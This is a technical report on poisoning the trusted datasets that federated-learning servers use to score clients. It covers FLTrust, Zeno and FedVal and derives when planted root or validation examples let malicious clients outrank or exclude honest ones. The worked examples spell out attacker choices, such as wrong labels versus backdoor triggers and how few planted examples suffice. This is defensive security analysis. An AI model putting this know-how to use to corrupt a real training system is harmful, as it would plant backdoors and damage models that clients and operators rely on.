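# Poisoning of the server's trusted dataset in federated learning defenses

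## What the server's trusted data does, and why it is assumed clean

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. The clients keep their raw examples and send a central server only changes to the model's parameters. According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction on the Gboard phone keyboard, the bank WeBank uses it for credit risk, and a group of more than ten pharmaceutical companies uses it for drug discovery.

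The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on, and a malicious client can send changes that damage the model. Some defenses give the server a small trusted dataset, which it uses to judge what the clients send. Nearly all of this work assumes that the trusted dataset is clean. An attacker who corrupts it can influence which clients' contributions the server accepts.

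### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server sends the current model, w, to all clients or a random subset of them. Client i trains a copy on its own data for one or more steps of stochastic gradient descent, each of which adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the model's error on a batch of examples. It then returns the client update, gᵢ, which is its trained copy minus w. The update is a vector with one number for each parameter, so it has a direction and a length. The server uses an aggregation rule to combine the client updates into a single vector, g, and sets the new model to w + αg, where α is the learning rate. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, this cycle repeats for 1,000 to 2,500 rounds.

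The standard aggregation rule, FedAvg, averages the client updates and weights each client by its number of training examples. It has no defense against malicious clients. If n clients have equal weight and the other clients' updates sum to S, a single malicious client can make the average equal any vector v by sending nv − S. Without knowing S, it can still send a vector large enough to dominate the average.

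### What malicious clients try to do

An attacker can take over genuine clients or register fake ones, known as Sybils. The attacker can then poison the data those clients train on, or skip the training and write the client updates directly, which does far more harm. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on handwritten digits, with 20 of 100 clients malicious and a plain average as the aggregation rule. Optimized poisoned examples, spread over the malicious clients, raised the model's error rate from 0.10 to 0.15, while crafted updates raised it to 0.54.

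Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model unusable by causing errors on as many inputs as possible. A backdoor attack adds a response to a trigger the attacker has chosen and leaves the model's ordinary behavior unchanged.

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, describe a backdoor in a model that sorts sketches into ten classes, including donut. Each malicious client takes a fifth of its training sketches, none of them donuts, turns a fixed pattern of 32 pixels in the bottom-right corner white, and relabels the sketches "donut". After 50 rounds of FedAvg with three malicious clients out of ten, the model classified 21.9% of non-donut sketches carrying the pattern as donuts. With five malicious clients the figure was 31.3%, against a background rate of 0.4%. Accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by at most about half a percentage point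 in these two runs, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have had little reason to investigate.

### Why comparing clients with one another is not enough

Before trusted datasets came into use, most defenses looked for outliers among the client updates. The median rule takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. Trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum picks the single client update with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, where n is the number of clients and f is the assumed number of malicious ones.

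All of these rules limit how far a client's update can differ from the others, but an attacker can still do damage within that limit. In Fang and colleagues' attack, the attacker estimates in every round which way the model would move without an attack, then computes the malicious updates that push the aggregate furthest in the opposite direction under the rule in use. Against Krum, this raised a neural network's error rate on handwritten digits from 0.11 to 0.75.

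Cao and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of a "root of trust". The server has only client updates to go on, and any of them could be malicious. If the malicious updates form the tightest cluster, Krum selects one of them. Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *H+* that rules of this type therefore typically need an honest majority, and they present clean data as the way around that requirement. The server can't safely rely on an honest majority where an attacker can register clients at will. Perifanis and Pavlidis note that, because clients' data differ, a filter for unusual updates can also exclude honest clients whose data are unusual but legitimate.

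### The FLTrust rule

FLTrust supplies the missing outside reference through a trusted dataset held by the server, called the root dataset. In each round, the server trains on this dataset just as a client trains on its own data.

1. The server trains a copy of the current model on the root dataset. The resulting change in parameters is the reference update, g₀.
2. For each client update it computes the cosine similarity with the reference update, cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖). This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The trust score is TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ), so a client update that points away from the reference scores zero.
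3. It rescales every client update to the length of the reference update: ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score: g = Σ TSᵢ ḡᵢ / Σ TSᵢ. The new model is w + αg.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the reference update is (1, 0), and three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (−10, 0) and (6, 8). A plain average gives roughly (−1.07, 2.87), which moves the first parameter in the wrong direction. Under FLTrust, the first client scores 0.8, and its update already has the same length as the reference update. The second scores 0 and is excluded. The third scores 0.6, and FLTrust rescales its update to the reference update's length, giving (0.6, 0.8). The aggregate is about (0.71, 0.69). If the third client is malicious, it still has considerable influence because the angle between its update and the reference update is less than 90 degrees.

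Cao and colleagues tested the rule with one part removed at a time, on handwritten digits distributed unevenly among the clients. The full method had an error rate of 0.05 without an attack. Without the clipping at zero, the error rate was 0.28 with no attack and between 0.90 and 0.94 under every attack they tried. Without the rescaling, an attack that inflates the malicious clients' updates raised the error rate to 0.94.

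In another variant of FLTrust, a model trained on the root dataset alone had an error rate of 0.21, so 100 examples are far too few to replace the clients. In a further variant, the server included the reference update in the average with a trust score of 1, and an attack tailored to FLTrust raised the error rate to 0.94. The final rule therefore leaves the reference update out of the average. The server scores every client update against the direction of the reference update and rescales it to the same length, but nothing in the algorithm checks whether that direction or length is sound.

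### How well it works when the root data is clean

The main experiments used six datasets, a root dataset of 100 examples and, by default, 20% malicious clients. Cao and colleagues tested known attacks and an adaptive one they built. The adaptive attacker knows everything about the system, including the reference update and all honest updates, and searches for the malicious updates that most reverse the model's movement under the FLTrust rule. The table gives error rates under this attack for FLTrust and the median rule, and the largest share of malicious clients at which FLTrust still came close to FedAvg without an attack.

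| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | Median, adaptive attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | Malicious share withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, spread evenly | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | over 60% |
| Handwritten digits, spread unevenly | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 | over 40% |
| Clothing images | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.14 | up to 60% |
| Small color photographs | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.20 | up to 60% |
| Phone motion sensors | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | up to 40% |
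| Tissue slides | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.13 | over 40% |

In Cao and colleagues' tests with 20% malicious clients, no untargeted attack raised FLTrust's error rate more than 0.04 above that of FedAvg without an attack, and the backdoor succeeded on at most 3% of triggered inputs. The often-cited figure of 60% malicious clients holds for only some of the datasets. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger attacks than the ones they tested may exist.

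In the more recent sketch experiment, Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the server 1,000 root examples, 100 per class. FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% with three malicious clients and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five, without measurably lowering accuracy. Averaged over the rounds, honest clients had trust scores between 0.38 and 0.43 and malicious ones between 0.16 and 0.29. Every client scored above zero in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. It gave the malicious clients less weight (18.2% of the total instead of 34.3% when there were three) and cut their updates to a common length. With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was still rising slowly when training stopped, and when all ten clients were malicious, the backdoor succeeded about half the time. These were single runs, and the attackers did not try to evade the defense, but the results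 suggest that the gap between honest and malicious scores can be fairly narrow even with a clean root dataset.

### Testing updates on held-out data

Another family of defenses uses the trusted dataset for testing instead of training. In Fang and colleagues' version, the server computes the new model with and without each client's contribution, measures the error or loss of both models on a small validation dataset, and discards the clients whose contributions increase that error or loss the most. A later section, on corrupted validation data, gives the scoring formulas.

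### What the assumption is

FLTrust makes three separate assumptions about the server and its root dataset. The attack model of Cao and colleagues lets the attacker control any number of clients but not compromise the server. They also require the root dataset to be free of poison. Their convergence theorem assumes that the root data and every client's data are independent samples from the same distribution. This last condition can fail even without an attacker. *XFED* (2026) reports that a root dataset skewed towards one class makes FLTrust less accurate and easier to attack.

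The theorem depends heavily on the root data. It bounds the distance between the trained model and the best possible one "for an arbitrary number of malicious clients", provided that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The proof first shows that the aggregate's error, meaning its distance from the true gradient, is at most three times the error of the reference update plus twice the length of the true gradient. It then bounds the reference update's error by ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of root examples. If an attacker has chosen some of the root examples, this second step fails and the theorem gives no guarantee, however many clients are honest, because the bound does not depend on honest clients.

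Even with clean data, FLTrust's theorem guarantees less than it appears to. The proof sets the learning rate to α = μ/(2L²), where μ and L are the lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss, so μ is at most L. In each round, the bound then multiplies the remaining distance by √(1 − μ²/4L²) + μ/L plus a further positive term. This factor is greater than 1 for every permitted μ and L, so the bound never tightens. The case for FLTrust therefore rests on its experiments, in which the root dataset was clean because Cao and colleagues sampled it from the clients' unpoisoned training data.

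The FLTrust paper acknowledges that "FLTrust may not be robust against poisoned root dataset", which could be poisoned if it is collected from the Internet or if an insider tampers with it. The paper argues that because the dataset is small, a provider can gather a clean one itself "with a small cost", for instance by having employees create and label it.

This is a fair answer to poisoning through the Internet, but a weaker one to insider poisoning, because the insiders are the employees who create and label the data. The dataset's small size also has a drawback, since each example makes up a larger share of it. Someone who contributes ten examples to a root dataset of 100 controls 10% of it. This share is the corruption rate, written ε.

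Most later work still assumes that the server's data is clean. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, replace the FLTrust formula but still rely on a "vetted" root dataset at the server. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, scores clients on at least 1,024 clean examples that the server holds apart from the clients' data. *PoCQ* (2026) is an exception and has clients validate one another's updates. It argues that a shared validation dataset defeats the privacy purpose of federated learning and, citing earlier work, that a server often has no clean dataset.

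### Where trusted data comes from

A provider usually has five possible sources for its root dataset, and different people can tamper with each. Employees can produce the examples themselves, which leaves the dataset exposed to a disloyal employee or an outsider using an employee's account. Cao and colleagues say Google's employees do this by typing with Gboard. Paid labelers can mislabel on purpose, and whoever supplies the raw items can plant some before the labeling starts. Data from consenting users is closer to what clients hold, but an attacker can volunteer too, under as many names as the sign-up process allows. Training data kept from an earlier, centralized stage costs nothing extra, but it exposes the root dataset to anyone who could poison that data during collection or has had write access to it since. Original contributors, maintainers and whoever controls the sites that host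 the files can tamper with public datasets. These sources can overlap. The "clean" root dataset of Perifanis and Pavlidis was retained training data, but it came from Quick, Draw!, a public collection of sketches by players of an online game.

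## How corrupted root data changes trust scores

Examples that an attacker plants in the root dataset change trust scores indirectly, by changing the direction of the reference update. Each client's score depends on the angle between its update and that reference. How far the reference turns depends on how many examples the attacker planted and how badly the current model fits them compared with the clean ones. Five planted examples in a root dataset of 100 can therefore be almost harmless in the first rounds but give malicious clients higher trust scores than honest ones later in the same run.

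The simplified model below shows how corrupted root data changes trust scores. It is original to this report and appears to be untested.

### The reference update as a mixture

In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, the server takes a single gradient step per round. Each root example contributes one vector, the direction in which it would move the model, and the reference update is the average of these vectors. (The learning rate multiplies all of them equally and can be left out.) Now split the root examples into clean and planted ones. The clean examples' average contribution has length a and direction u, the planted examples' average contribution has length b and direction v, and u and v are vectors of length 1. With a corruption rate of ε, the reference update is

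g₀ = (1 − ε)a·u + εb·v

Because a and b are lengths of averages, examples that push the model in many different directions largely cancel. Planted examples of this kind make b small, while planted examples that all push the same way make it large.

Suppose also that every honest client update points along u and every malicious one along v. Malicious clients can easily produce updates along v by training the current model on copies of the planted examples.

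Write C = (1 − ε)a for the clean part of the reference update, P = εb for the poisoned part, and θ for the angle between u and v. The cosine similarities with the reference update are then

- honest clients: (C + P cos θ) / ‖g₀‖
- malicious clients: (P + C cos θ) / ‖g₀‖

The malicious value minus the honest value is (P − C)(1 − cos θ) / ‖g₀‖. The factor 1 − cos θ is positive unless u and v point in the same direction, so the sign depends only on P − C. Malicious updates therefore score higher than honest ones exactly when εb > (1 − ε)a, or equivalently, when the corruption rate ε exceeds a/(a + b).

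FLTrust clips negative values to zero, but this does not change the result. When P is larger than C, the malicious similarity is always positive because C cos θ is never lower than −C.

### Dilution, rank reversal and exclusion

While P is smaller than C, the planted examples only dilute the scores. Honest clients still score higher than malicious ones, but their scores drop slightly, and some malicious updates that a clean reference would have rejected get a positive score. With ε = 5% and a = b, FLTrust accepts updates up to 93 degrees away from u, slightly more than the 90 degrees it allows with a clean reference.

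Rank reversal begins when P exceeds C. FLTrust then gives each malicious client more weight than each honest client, though it may still include the honest ones. This does not give the attacker control of the model. When P equals C, all scores are equal, so two malicious clients out of ten have 20% of the weight, the same as under a plain average. If v is at right angles to u, the two malicious clients reach half the weight only when P is four times C.

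The server excludes honest clients only when their similarity falls to zero or below, which happens when cos θ ≤ −C/P. This requires v to point at least partly against u. When v is exactly opposite to u, exclusion begins as soon as the ranking reverses. At smaller obtuse angles, P must be larger than rank reversal requires. At 120 degrees, for example, it must be at least twice C. If the angle is 90 degrees or less, honest clients keep a positive score in this model as long as the clean root examples still contribute anything.

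The kind of poison affects the angle between the server's update and those of honest clients. An ordinary picture with the wrong label pushes the model directly against what it learns about that picture from honest clients. A backdoor example trains the model to respond to a trigger that honest data do not contain, so its direction is probably closer to a right angle to honest updates. An attacker would therefore do better to use wrong labels to exclude honest clients and backdoor examples to gain weight alongside them.

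### Why the threshold falls during training

The threshold a/(a + b) moves because a and b change as the model learns. According to Perifanis and Pavlidis, an example's gradient in the last layer of a classifier is the model's predicted probabilities minus the example's label, multiplied by the network's internal representation of the input. The gradient is therefore close to zero when the model confidently predicts the label, and large when the label contradicts a confident prediction.

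In a two-class example, the model represents all pictures of one kind in the same way and gives their true class a probability of q. The gradient of a correctly labeled picture is then proportional to 1 − q, and that of a mislabeled picture is proportional to q. Putting these into a/(a + b) gives a threshold of 1 − q for the corruption rate, which is the share of wrong labels among root pictures of that kind. The threshold is 50% for an untrained model with q = 0.5, 5% at q = 0.95, and 1% at q = 0.99. In a root dataset of 100 examples spread evenly over ten classes, a single wrong label makes up 10% of its class.

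In ordinary training, a large network would eventually memorize the wrong labels and b would shrink too. FLTrust largely prevents this because the server discards its own trained copy after each round. Only client updates change the shared model, and honest clients' updates don't train it to fit the planted examples. The gradients from those examples stay large until malicious clients gain enough weight to make the model fit them.

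The threshold starts low when the model being fine-tuned is already accurate. Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch classifier had reached 97.5% accuracy and an average test loss of 0.097 before its federated stage began. That loss corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 0.91 for the right class, so the two-class formula gives a threshold of roughly 9% in the first federated round. The true figure may be lower, since the model had probably already trained on most of the root dataset's images. Cao and colleagues started from random parameters, where the threshold is much higher.

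Random sampling makes the trust scores vary more from round to round. By default, Cao and colleagues' server computes the reference update from a random batch of 32 of the 100 root examples on most of their datasets. If five of the 100 are poisoned, about 14% of batches contain none of them, while about 19% contain three or more, which puts the corruption rate above 9% in those rounds. At b = 1 and a = 0.1, the ranking would not reverse if the server used the whole root dataset, but with batches of 32 it would reverse in nearly one round in five. A larger batch would make the scores steadier.

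An attacker can also choose bad examples that have a larger effect on the gradient. The gradient includes the network's representation of the input, so an unusual input that produces large internal values changes the gradient more than an ordinary input with the same wrong label. The number of bad examples therefore doesn't fully measure the danger.

### A worked example

Suppose ε = 5% and b = 1, with eight honest clients and two malicious ones. Early in training, a = 1. If v is perpendicular to u, then C = 0.95, P = 0.05 and the reference update has length √(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.951. Honest clients score 0.95/0.951 ≈ 0.999 and malicious ones 0.05/0.951 ≈ 0.053. The two malicious clients together receive about 1.3% of the total weight.

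With b fixed at 1, malicious clients score higher than honest ones when a falls below 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. At a = 0.05, honest clients score about 0.69 and malicious ones about 0.73, and the malicious weight is about 21%. The table also includes a later stage, with a = 0.01, and two other directions for v.

| Direction of v | a | Honest score | Malicious score | Malicious weight | Length of reference update |
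|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to u | 1 | 0.999 | 0.053 | 1.3% | 0.951 |
| At right angles to u | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 21% | 0.069 |
| At right angles to u | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 57% | 0.051 |
| 120 degrees from u | 1 | 0.999 | 0 | 0% | 0.926 |
| 120 degrees from u | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 23% | 0.049 |
| 120 degrees from u | 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.046 |
| Opposite to u | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.900 |
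| Opposite to u | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Opposite to u | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.041 |

The corruption rate is the same in every row, so the differences come from the direction of the poison and how well the model fits the clean data. The model can keep learning the honest task even after the ranking reverses. At a = 0.05 with v at right angles to u, the aggregate still moves the model almost four times as far along u as along v.

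A malicious weight of 21% is also close to the 20% that a plain average would give. In the sketch experiment of Perifanis and Pavlidis, FLTrust limited the backdoor even though three malicious clients held a similar weight. Most of those clients' data was clean, however, so clients with more poisoned data could do more damage at the same weight. The serious cases in the table are those where honest clients score zero or close to it.

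### Why the effect may limit itself

The reference update also sets the size of each step. When v opposes u, the clean and poisoned parts cancel near the threshold, and the reference becomes very short. At a = 0.05 the malicious clients have all the weight, but the step is only 0.0025 long, a twentieth of the 0.05 that a clean root dataset would give at the same moment.

The protection is weaker when v is at right angles to u, because nothing cancels. The reference update is then 0.069 long, slightly longer than a clean one. The protection also depends on the optimizer. Perifanis and Pavlidis train the server's copy of the model with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. This tends to keep steps at a similar length even when the gradients are small, so cancellation would shorten the reference update much less.

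When malicious updates push the model away from the honest task, it fits the clean root examples less well and a rises. Once C is larger than P again, honest clients regain their lead and push the model back. Training would then tend to settle near the optimum of the poisoned root data, where the two parts balance. With ordinary-sized gradient steps, the model should hover there without getting steadily worse.

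The harm done by that optimum depends on how the root data is poisoned. If one in ten root pictures of a class has the wrong label, the optimum in the two-class example is at q = 0.9. The model is less confident but still picks the right class. Scattered label errors may therefore reduce accuracy very little, even though they reverse the scores late in training. An attacker does much more damage by concentrating wrong labels in one class until they outnumber the right ones there.

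With a backdoor, one model can classify ordinary pictures correctly and also respond to the trigger, so the model that best fits the poisoned root data contains a working backdoor. As the model learns the trigger, b shrinks, malicious clients' trust scores fall and the ranking may return to normal. Someone who looked only at the scores from the last rounds could miss the period when the attack succeeded.

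None of this puts a firm limit on the damage, because the malicious clients do not have to keep sending v. They could instead run an adaptive attack like the one Cao and colleagues tried against a clean reference. The effect of such an attack against a poisoned reference is unknown, and it could prevent training from converging.

### Honest updates that do not agree

Honest clients hold different data, so their updates point in different directions. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured average trust scores of about 0.4 for honest clients against a clean reference. Assuming that all honest updates point along u would raise those scores to 1, which makes FLTrust look better than it is.

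Suppose u and v are at right angles, the average cosine between an honest update and u is ρ, and the rest of the update is at right angles to both u and v. The ranking then reverses when P exceeds ρC. With ρ = 0.4 and a = b, the threshold is a corruption rate of 29% instead of 50%. In the worked example, reversal begins at a = 0.13 instead of 0.053. Diversity among honest clients therefore helps the attacker, because malicious clients can coordinate their updates and honest clients cannot.

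These figures probably overstate the effect in the sketch experiment. Part of the gap between 0.4 and 1 may come from noise in the reference update, which lowers every score by the same proportion without changing their ranking. Still, a threshold calculated for identical honest clients is likely to be too generous for a real population. Honest updates may also agree less as training goes on, once the model has learned the features they share and what remains is mostly each client's own unusual data.

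### Letting the reference update into the model

The original FLTrust rule averages only client updates, so poisoned root data can change the weight given to each update and the length of the step, but cannot add a direction that no client sent. An attacker who controls root examples but no clients can therefore favor some honest clients over others, exclude some, or slow training. The attacker cannot directly insert a backdoor that no client's update contains, although some variants of FLTrust lack this protection.

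In the variant that Cao and colleagues call "withServer", the reference update joins the average with full weight. Even with clean root data, its error rate was 0.94 under the adaptive attack, compared with 0.06 for the normal rule. The variant was slightly worse without an attack (0.07 compared with 0.05), and its error rate reached only 0.10 under the other attacks. Cao and colleagues attribute the poorer results to the small root dataset, which may not match the clients' data, and to the reference update's full score, which reduces the honest clients' contributions. This plausibly explains the small differences but does not obviously account for the jump to 0.94, which they do not analyze further.

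Poisoned root data would also corrupt the average directly, because the average includes the reference update. The reference update's share is largest when the client updates point away from it. In the worked example with a = 1 and v at right angles, it would get about 11% of the total weight. With v opposite to u and a = 0.05, it would get a third, and the two malicious clients would get the rest. Without the malicious clients, it would get all the weight, because every honest client would score zero.

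A fallback rule can have the same result. When every score is zero, the FLTrust formula divides by zero, so an implementation needs a rule for that case. Perifanis and Pavlidis apply the reference update directly. This trains the shared model on the root data for one round, which is reasonable if the data is clean but lets an attacker who has poisoned it corrupt the model without controlling any clients. The rule never took effect in their experiments. It is more likely to matter in a system that samples only a few clients per round, where a root data batch with several poisoned examples might happen to produce a reference update that opposes all of the clients' updates. Leaving the model unchanged for that round is safer, and repeated rounds with all-zero scores would be a reason to examine the root dataset.

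BR-DRAG, the method of Xiao and colleagues, mixes the reference update into every client update, and the reference's share grows with the angle between the two. At the setting they use in their experiments, an update at right angles to the reference becomes half reference, and an update that points the opposite way becomes the reference entirely. They want to keep honest clients with unusual data in the average, where FLTrust might exclude them. But if poisoned root data turned the reference against the honest clients, BR-DRAG would replace their updates with the poisoned reference. In the worked example with v opposite to u and a = 0.05, all ten clients would contribute exactly the reference update, whether or not any were malicious.

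A buyer or auditor therefore needs to know which version of a defense a system runs, because the same poisoned examples can do considerably more harm in some versions than in others. The description "uses a root dataset to score clients" covers all of them.

### How the derivation compares with published results

No published experiment appears to show poisoned root data inverting trust scores. In the closest test, Xiao and colleagues contaminated between 0 and 10% of a 3,000-image root dataset. Accuracy fell as contamination increased, which they attribute to a reference update that no longer matches the true direction of descent. This agrees with the derivation, but they did not report the scores of honest and malicious clients, so it is unclear whether the ranking reversed.

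The contamination in the experiment was also a form of noise. Noise has no consistent direction, so the contributions of the bad examples largely cancel and b stays small. The experiment therefore probably shows the effect of diluting the clean data. An attacker who chose examples that all push in the same direction could get a stronger effect from the same corruption rate.

The comparison with FLTrust in that paper also does not settle how the original rule would behave. In Xiao and colleagues' FLTrust baseline, each client's contribution points along the reference update, and the client affects only its length. Cao and colleagues' original rule keeps the client's own direction. Poison in the root dataset therefore enters the model directly in the baseline, but not under the original rule.

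The same paper's convergence proof assumes that the average of honest updates, with weights that depend on their lengths, has a positive cosine similarity with the reference. Xiao and colleagues checked this during training and found that it held in every round. They had first filtered the root dataset for wrong labels and outliers, so the check describes the clean case. Excluding all honest clients would break the assumption, but rank reversal alone would not, since honest clients can score lower than malicious ones and still score above zero.

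There is more evidence on root data that are clean but unrepresentative, which can lower the scores of honest updates in a similar way. *KeTS* (2025) reports that FLTrust often mistakes honest updates for outliers when the clients' data differ greatly from the root dataset. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, suggest that FLTrust may then give honest updates low scores while letting adversarial ones influence the model. That is close to rank reversal, but they suggest it to explain accuracy results and did not measure the scores.

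One of Rassou and Gonzalez's experiments used wildlife photographs from camera traps in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, with ten clients for each. FLTrust's accuracy fell from 0.64 without an attack to 0.43 under an attack designed against trimmed mean. Their own method, which keeps a separate root dataset for each group of similar clients, fell only from 0.65 to 0.60. Plain averaging was the most accurate both with and without the attack. A reference that leads the server to score honest clients wrongly could produce this pattern, but so could other factors, such as the short runs of 200 rounds and the use of an attack that was not designed against plain averaging.

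The derivation could be tested directly with Perifanis and Pavlidis's published code, which already records every client's trust score. One 50-round FLTrust run takes about 12 seconds after the images have been preprocessed. Someone could relabel 10, 50 or 100 of the 1,000 root images, give the malicious clients the same examples and plot the scores of honest and malicious clients. If the derivation is right, the scores will cross at a lower corruption rate when the model starts out well trained, and wrong labels will push honest clients' scores towards zero sooner than backdoor examples will.

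## How corrupted validation data changes accept and reject decisions

A server tests models on its validation dataset but does not train on it, so a planted example cannot enter the model directly. It can only change which clients the server accepts, or how much weight they get. The number of examples an attacker needs depends on what the server measures and on how close the competing models already are. (A later section covers defenses in which clients do the testing.)

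### Rejection by error rate and by loss

Fang and colleagues' two rules run before an ordinary aggregation rule such as trimmed mean. Both compare the new model built with a client's update (A) to the new model built without it (B).

- Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) computes the error impact, E(A) − E(B), where E is the share of validation examples the model gets wrong.
- Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) computes the loss impact, L(A) − L(B), where L is the average cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label.

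Let c be an assumed upper limit on the number of malicious clients. Under either rule, the server discards the c clients with the largest impact and aggregates the rest. A combined version discards every client that either rule would discard.

ERR and LFR gave mixed results even with clean validation data. The experiment used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 validation examples of handwritten digits. An attack designed against trimmed mean raised that rule's error rate from 0.12 to 0.23. ERR reduced it only to 0.21, while LFR restored it to 0.12. Under an attack designed against Krum, Krum's error rate was 0.72 without a validation test, 0.62 with ERR and 0.58 with LFR. In some cases the tests increased the error rate, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest clients.

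ERR's weakness probably comes partly from its coarse scale. With 100 validation examples, the error rate moves in steps of 0.01, and leaving out one client of 100 often changes no prediction. Many clients then tie with an impact of zero, so a planted example near the model's decision boundary could put an honest client at the top of the removal list. LFR detects much smaller changes, but a single bad example can also affect it much more, as the worked example below shows.

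### Zeno

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, test each update separately. With gᵢ as the client update and w as the current model, the score is

Scoreᵢ = f(w) − f(w + γgᵢ) − ρ‖gᵢ‖²

Here f is the average loss on a few validation examples, γ is the learning rate and ρ sets the penalty on large updates. A client scores well if its update lowers the validation loss without being very large. The server ranks the clients by score, drops an assumed number of faulty clients from the bottom and averages the remaining updates with equal weight. In experiments with 20 clients and small color photographs, Zeno still trained a usable model when 12 of the clients were faulty.

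The convergence proof assumes that f is an unbiased estimate of the true loss F. With a corruption rate of ε, the expected value of f is (1 − ε)F + εG, where G is the loss on the planted examples. Updates that lower this mixture then receive higher scores, and the proof no longer guarantees progress on F.

Zeno's small validation samples make its decisions more erratic from round to round. The server draws new examples each round after the updates arrive, and the experiments used only four at a time. If 5% of the dataset is planted, about 19% of rounds include at least one planted example, and planted examples then make up at least a quarter of the sample. Drawing the examples late keeps clients from tailoring updates to a particular sample, but it doesn't help much if the attacker knows what the planted examples look like. Malicious clients can then fit their updates to those examples every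 round and benefit whenever one is drawn.

Xie and colleagues argue that one example per round is enough in theory, and training with one example still worked in their experiments. However, *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) reports an error in the proof. The new model depends on the examples the server used to select updates, so its expected loss on those examples is not its true loss. This weakens the theoretical case for very small samples even when the data is clean.

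AutoBANT, one of the replacements Molodtsov and colleagues propose, searches directly for the client weights that minimize validation loss. It works without assuming a number of malicious clients, but it does assume that the server's data is uncorrupted. If an attacker planted examples in that data, the same search would favor clients whose updates fit those examples.

### FedVal

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, weight clients by their validation performance instead of removing a fixed number. For each class k, the server measures client i's loss Lₖᵢ, the average L̄ₖ over clients, and the mean absolute deviation Dₖ. The score adds up the results over all classes:

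Sᵢ = Σₖ [ max(1, (L̄ₖ/L̄)ᵖ) · s(L̄ₖ − Lₖᵢ)/Dₖ + Cs ]

L̄ is the average loss over the whole dataset. The new model is w + Σ Sᵢgᵢ / Σ Sᵢ. A client with average losses gets the baseline Cs for each class, and a client with lower losses gets more. In the experiments, s and C were both 3 and p started at 3. The score also included a similar term for overall loss, with s = 5.

The factor (L̄ₖ/L̄)ᵖ gives extra weight to classes on which the models perform poorly, so that rare classes are not neglected. But a wrong label also makes a class look poorly learned.

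Suppose there are ten classes with ten validation examples each, eight honest clients and two malicious ones. Every model has a loss of 0.1 on correctly labeled examples. An attacker relabels one example. Honest models have a loss of 4 on it, while malicious models are trained to fit it and have a loss of 0.1. Averaged over the ten clients, the loss is 0.41 in the affected class and 0.13 overall, so the class counts 31 times as much as any other. If the defense computes the deviation across clients, honest clients score about 44 and malicious ones about 350, so one wrong label in 100 gives the two malicious clients two thirds of the total weight.

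This is close to a worst case. Real clients also differ on the other nine classes, and the advantage would shrink as the shared model learned the wrong label. But FedVal's automatic tuning might not help. Each round, the server tries several values of p and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss, and on poisoned data that could be the value that gives malicious clients more weight.

### One planted example in 100

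Suppose the server compares an honest model and a backdoored one on 100 validation examples. The honest model classifies 90% of clean examples correctly. The backdoored model classifies 89% of them correctly and assigns the attacker's label to every example that contains the trigger.

With no planted examples, the honest model is expected to score 90 out of 100 and the backdoored model 89, so the honest model ranks higher. If the attacker replaces one example with a triggered one carrying the attacker's label, the honest model gets it wrong and the backdoored model gets it right. Their expected scores become 0.90 × 99 = 89.10 and 0.89 × 99 + 1 = 89.11, so the backdoored model ranks higher. With eight planted examples, the honest model is expected to score 82.8 and the backdoored model 89.9.

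More generally, let m be the honest model's lead on clean examples, as a fraction. The order reverses when ε > m(1 − ε), or equivalently ε > m/(1 + m). The table shows how many planted examples this takes.

| Honest model's lead on clean data | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 percentage points | 5 | 48 | 477 |
| 10 percentage points | 10 | 91 | 910 |

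A larger dataset forces the attacker to plant more examples, but the fraction of corrupted examples it can tolerate stays the same. That fraction depends on the margin between client updates, which is usually widest early in training, when honest updates still improve the model a lot, and shrinks as the model converges.

The backdoor does not have to work every time for planted validation examples to favor the backdoored model. With three malicious clients and plain averaging, the sketch backdoor of Perifanis and Pavlidis worked about a fifth of the time and reduced accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. Each planted example would then add an average of about a fifth of a correct answer to that model's score, and three in 100 would be enough to put it ahead of a clean model.

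These are expected counts, and a real sample of 100 is noisy. If the 90% and 89% models disagree on 5% of clean inputs, the backdoored model will score strictly higher in about a quarter of clean samples of that size and tie in about a sixth. With one planted example, either model is about equally likely to score higher. With eight, the wrong result is almost certain. A larger dataset reduces this sampling noise.

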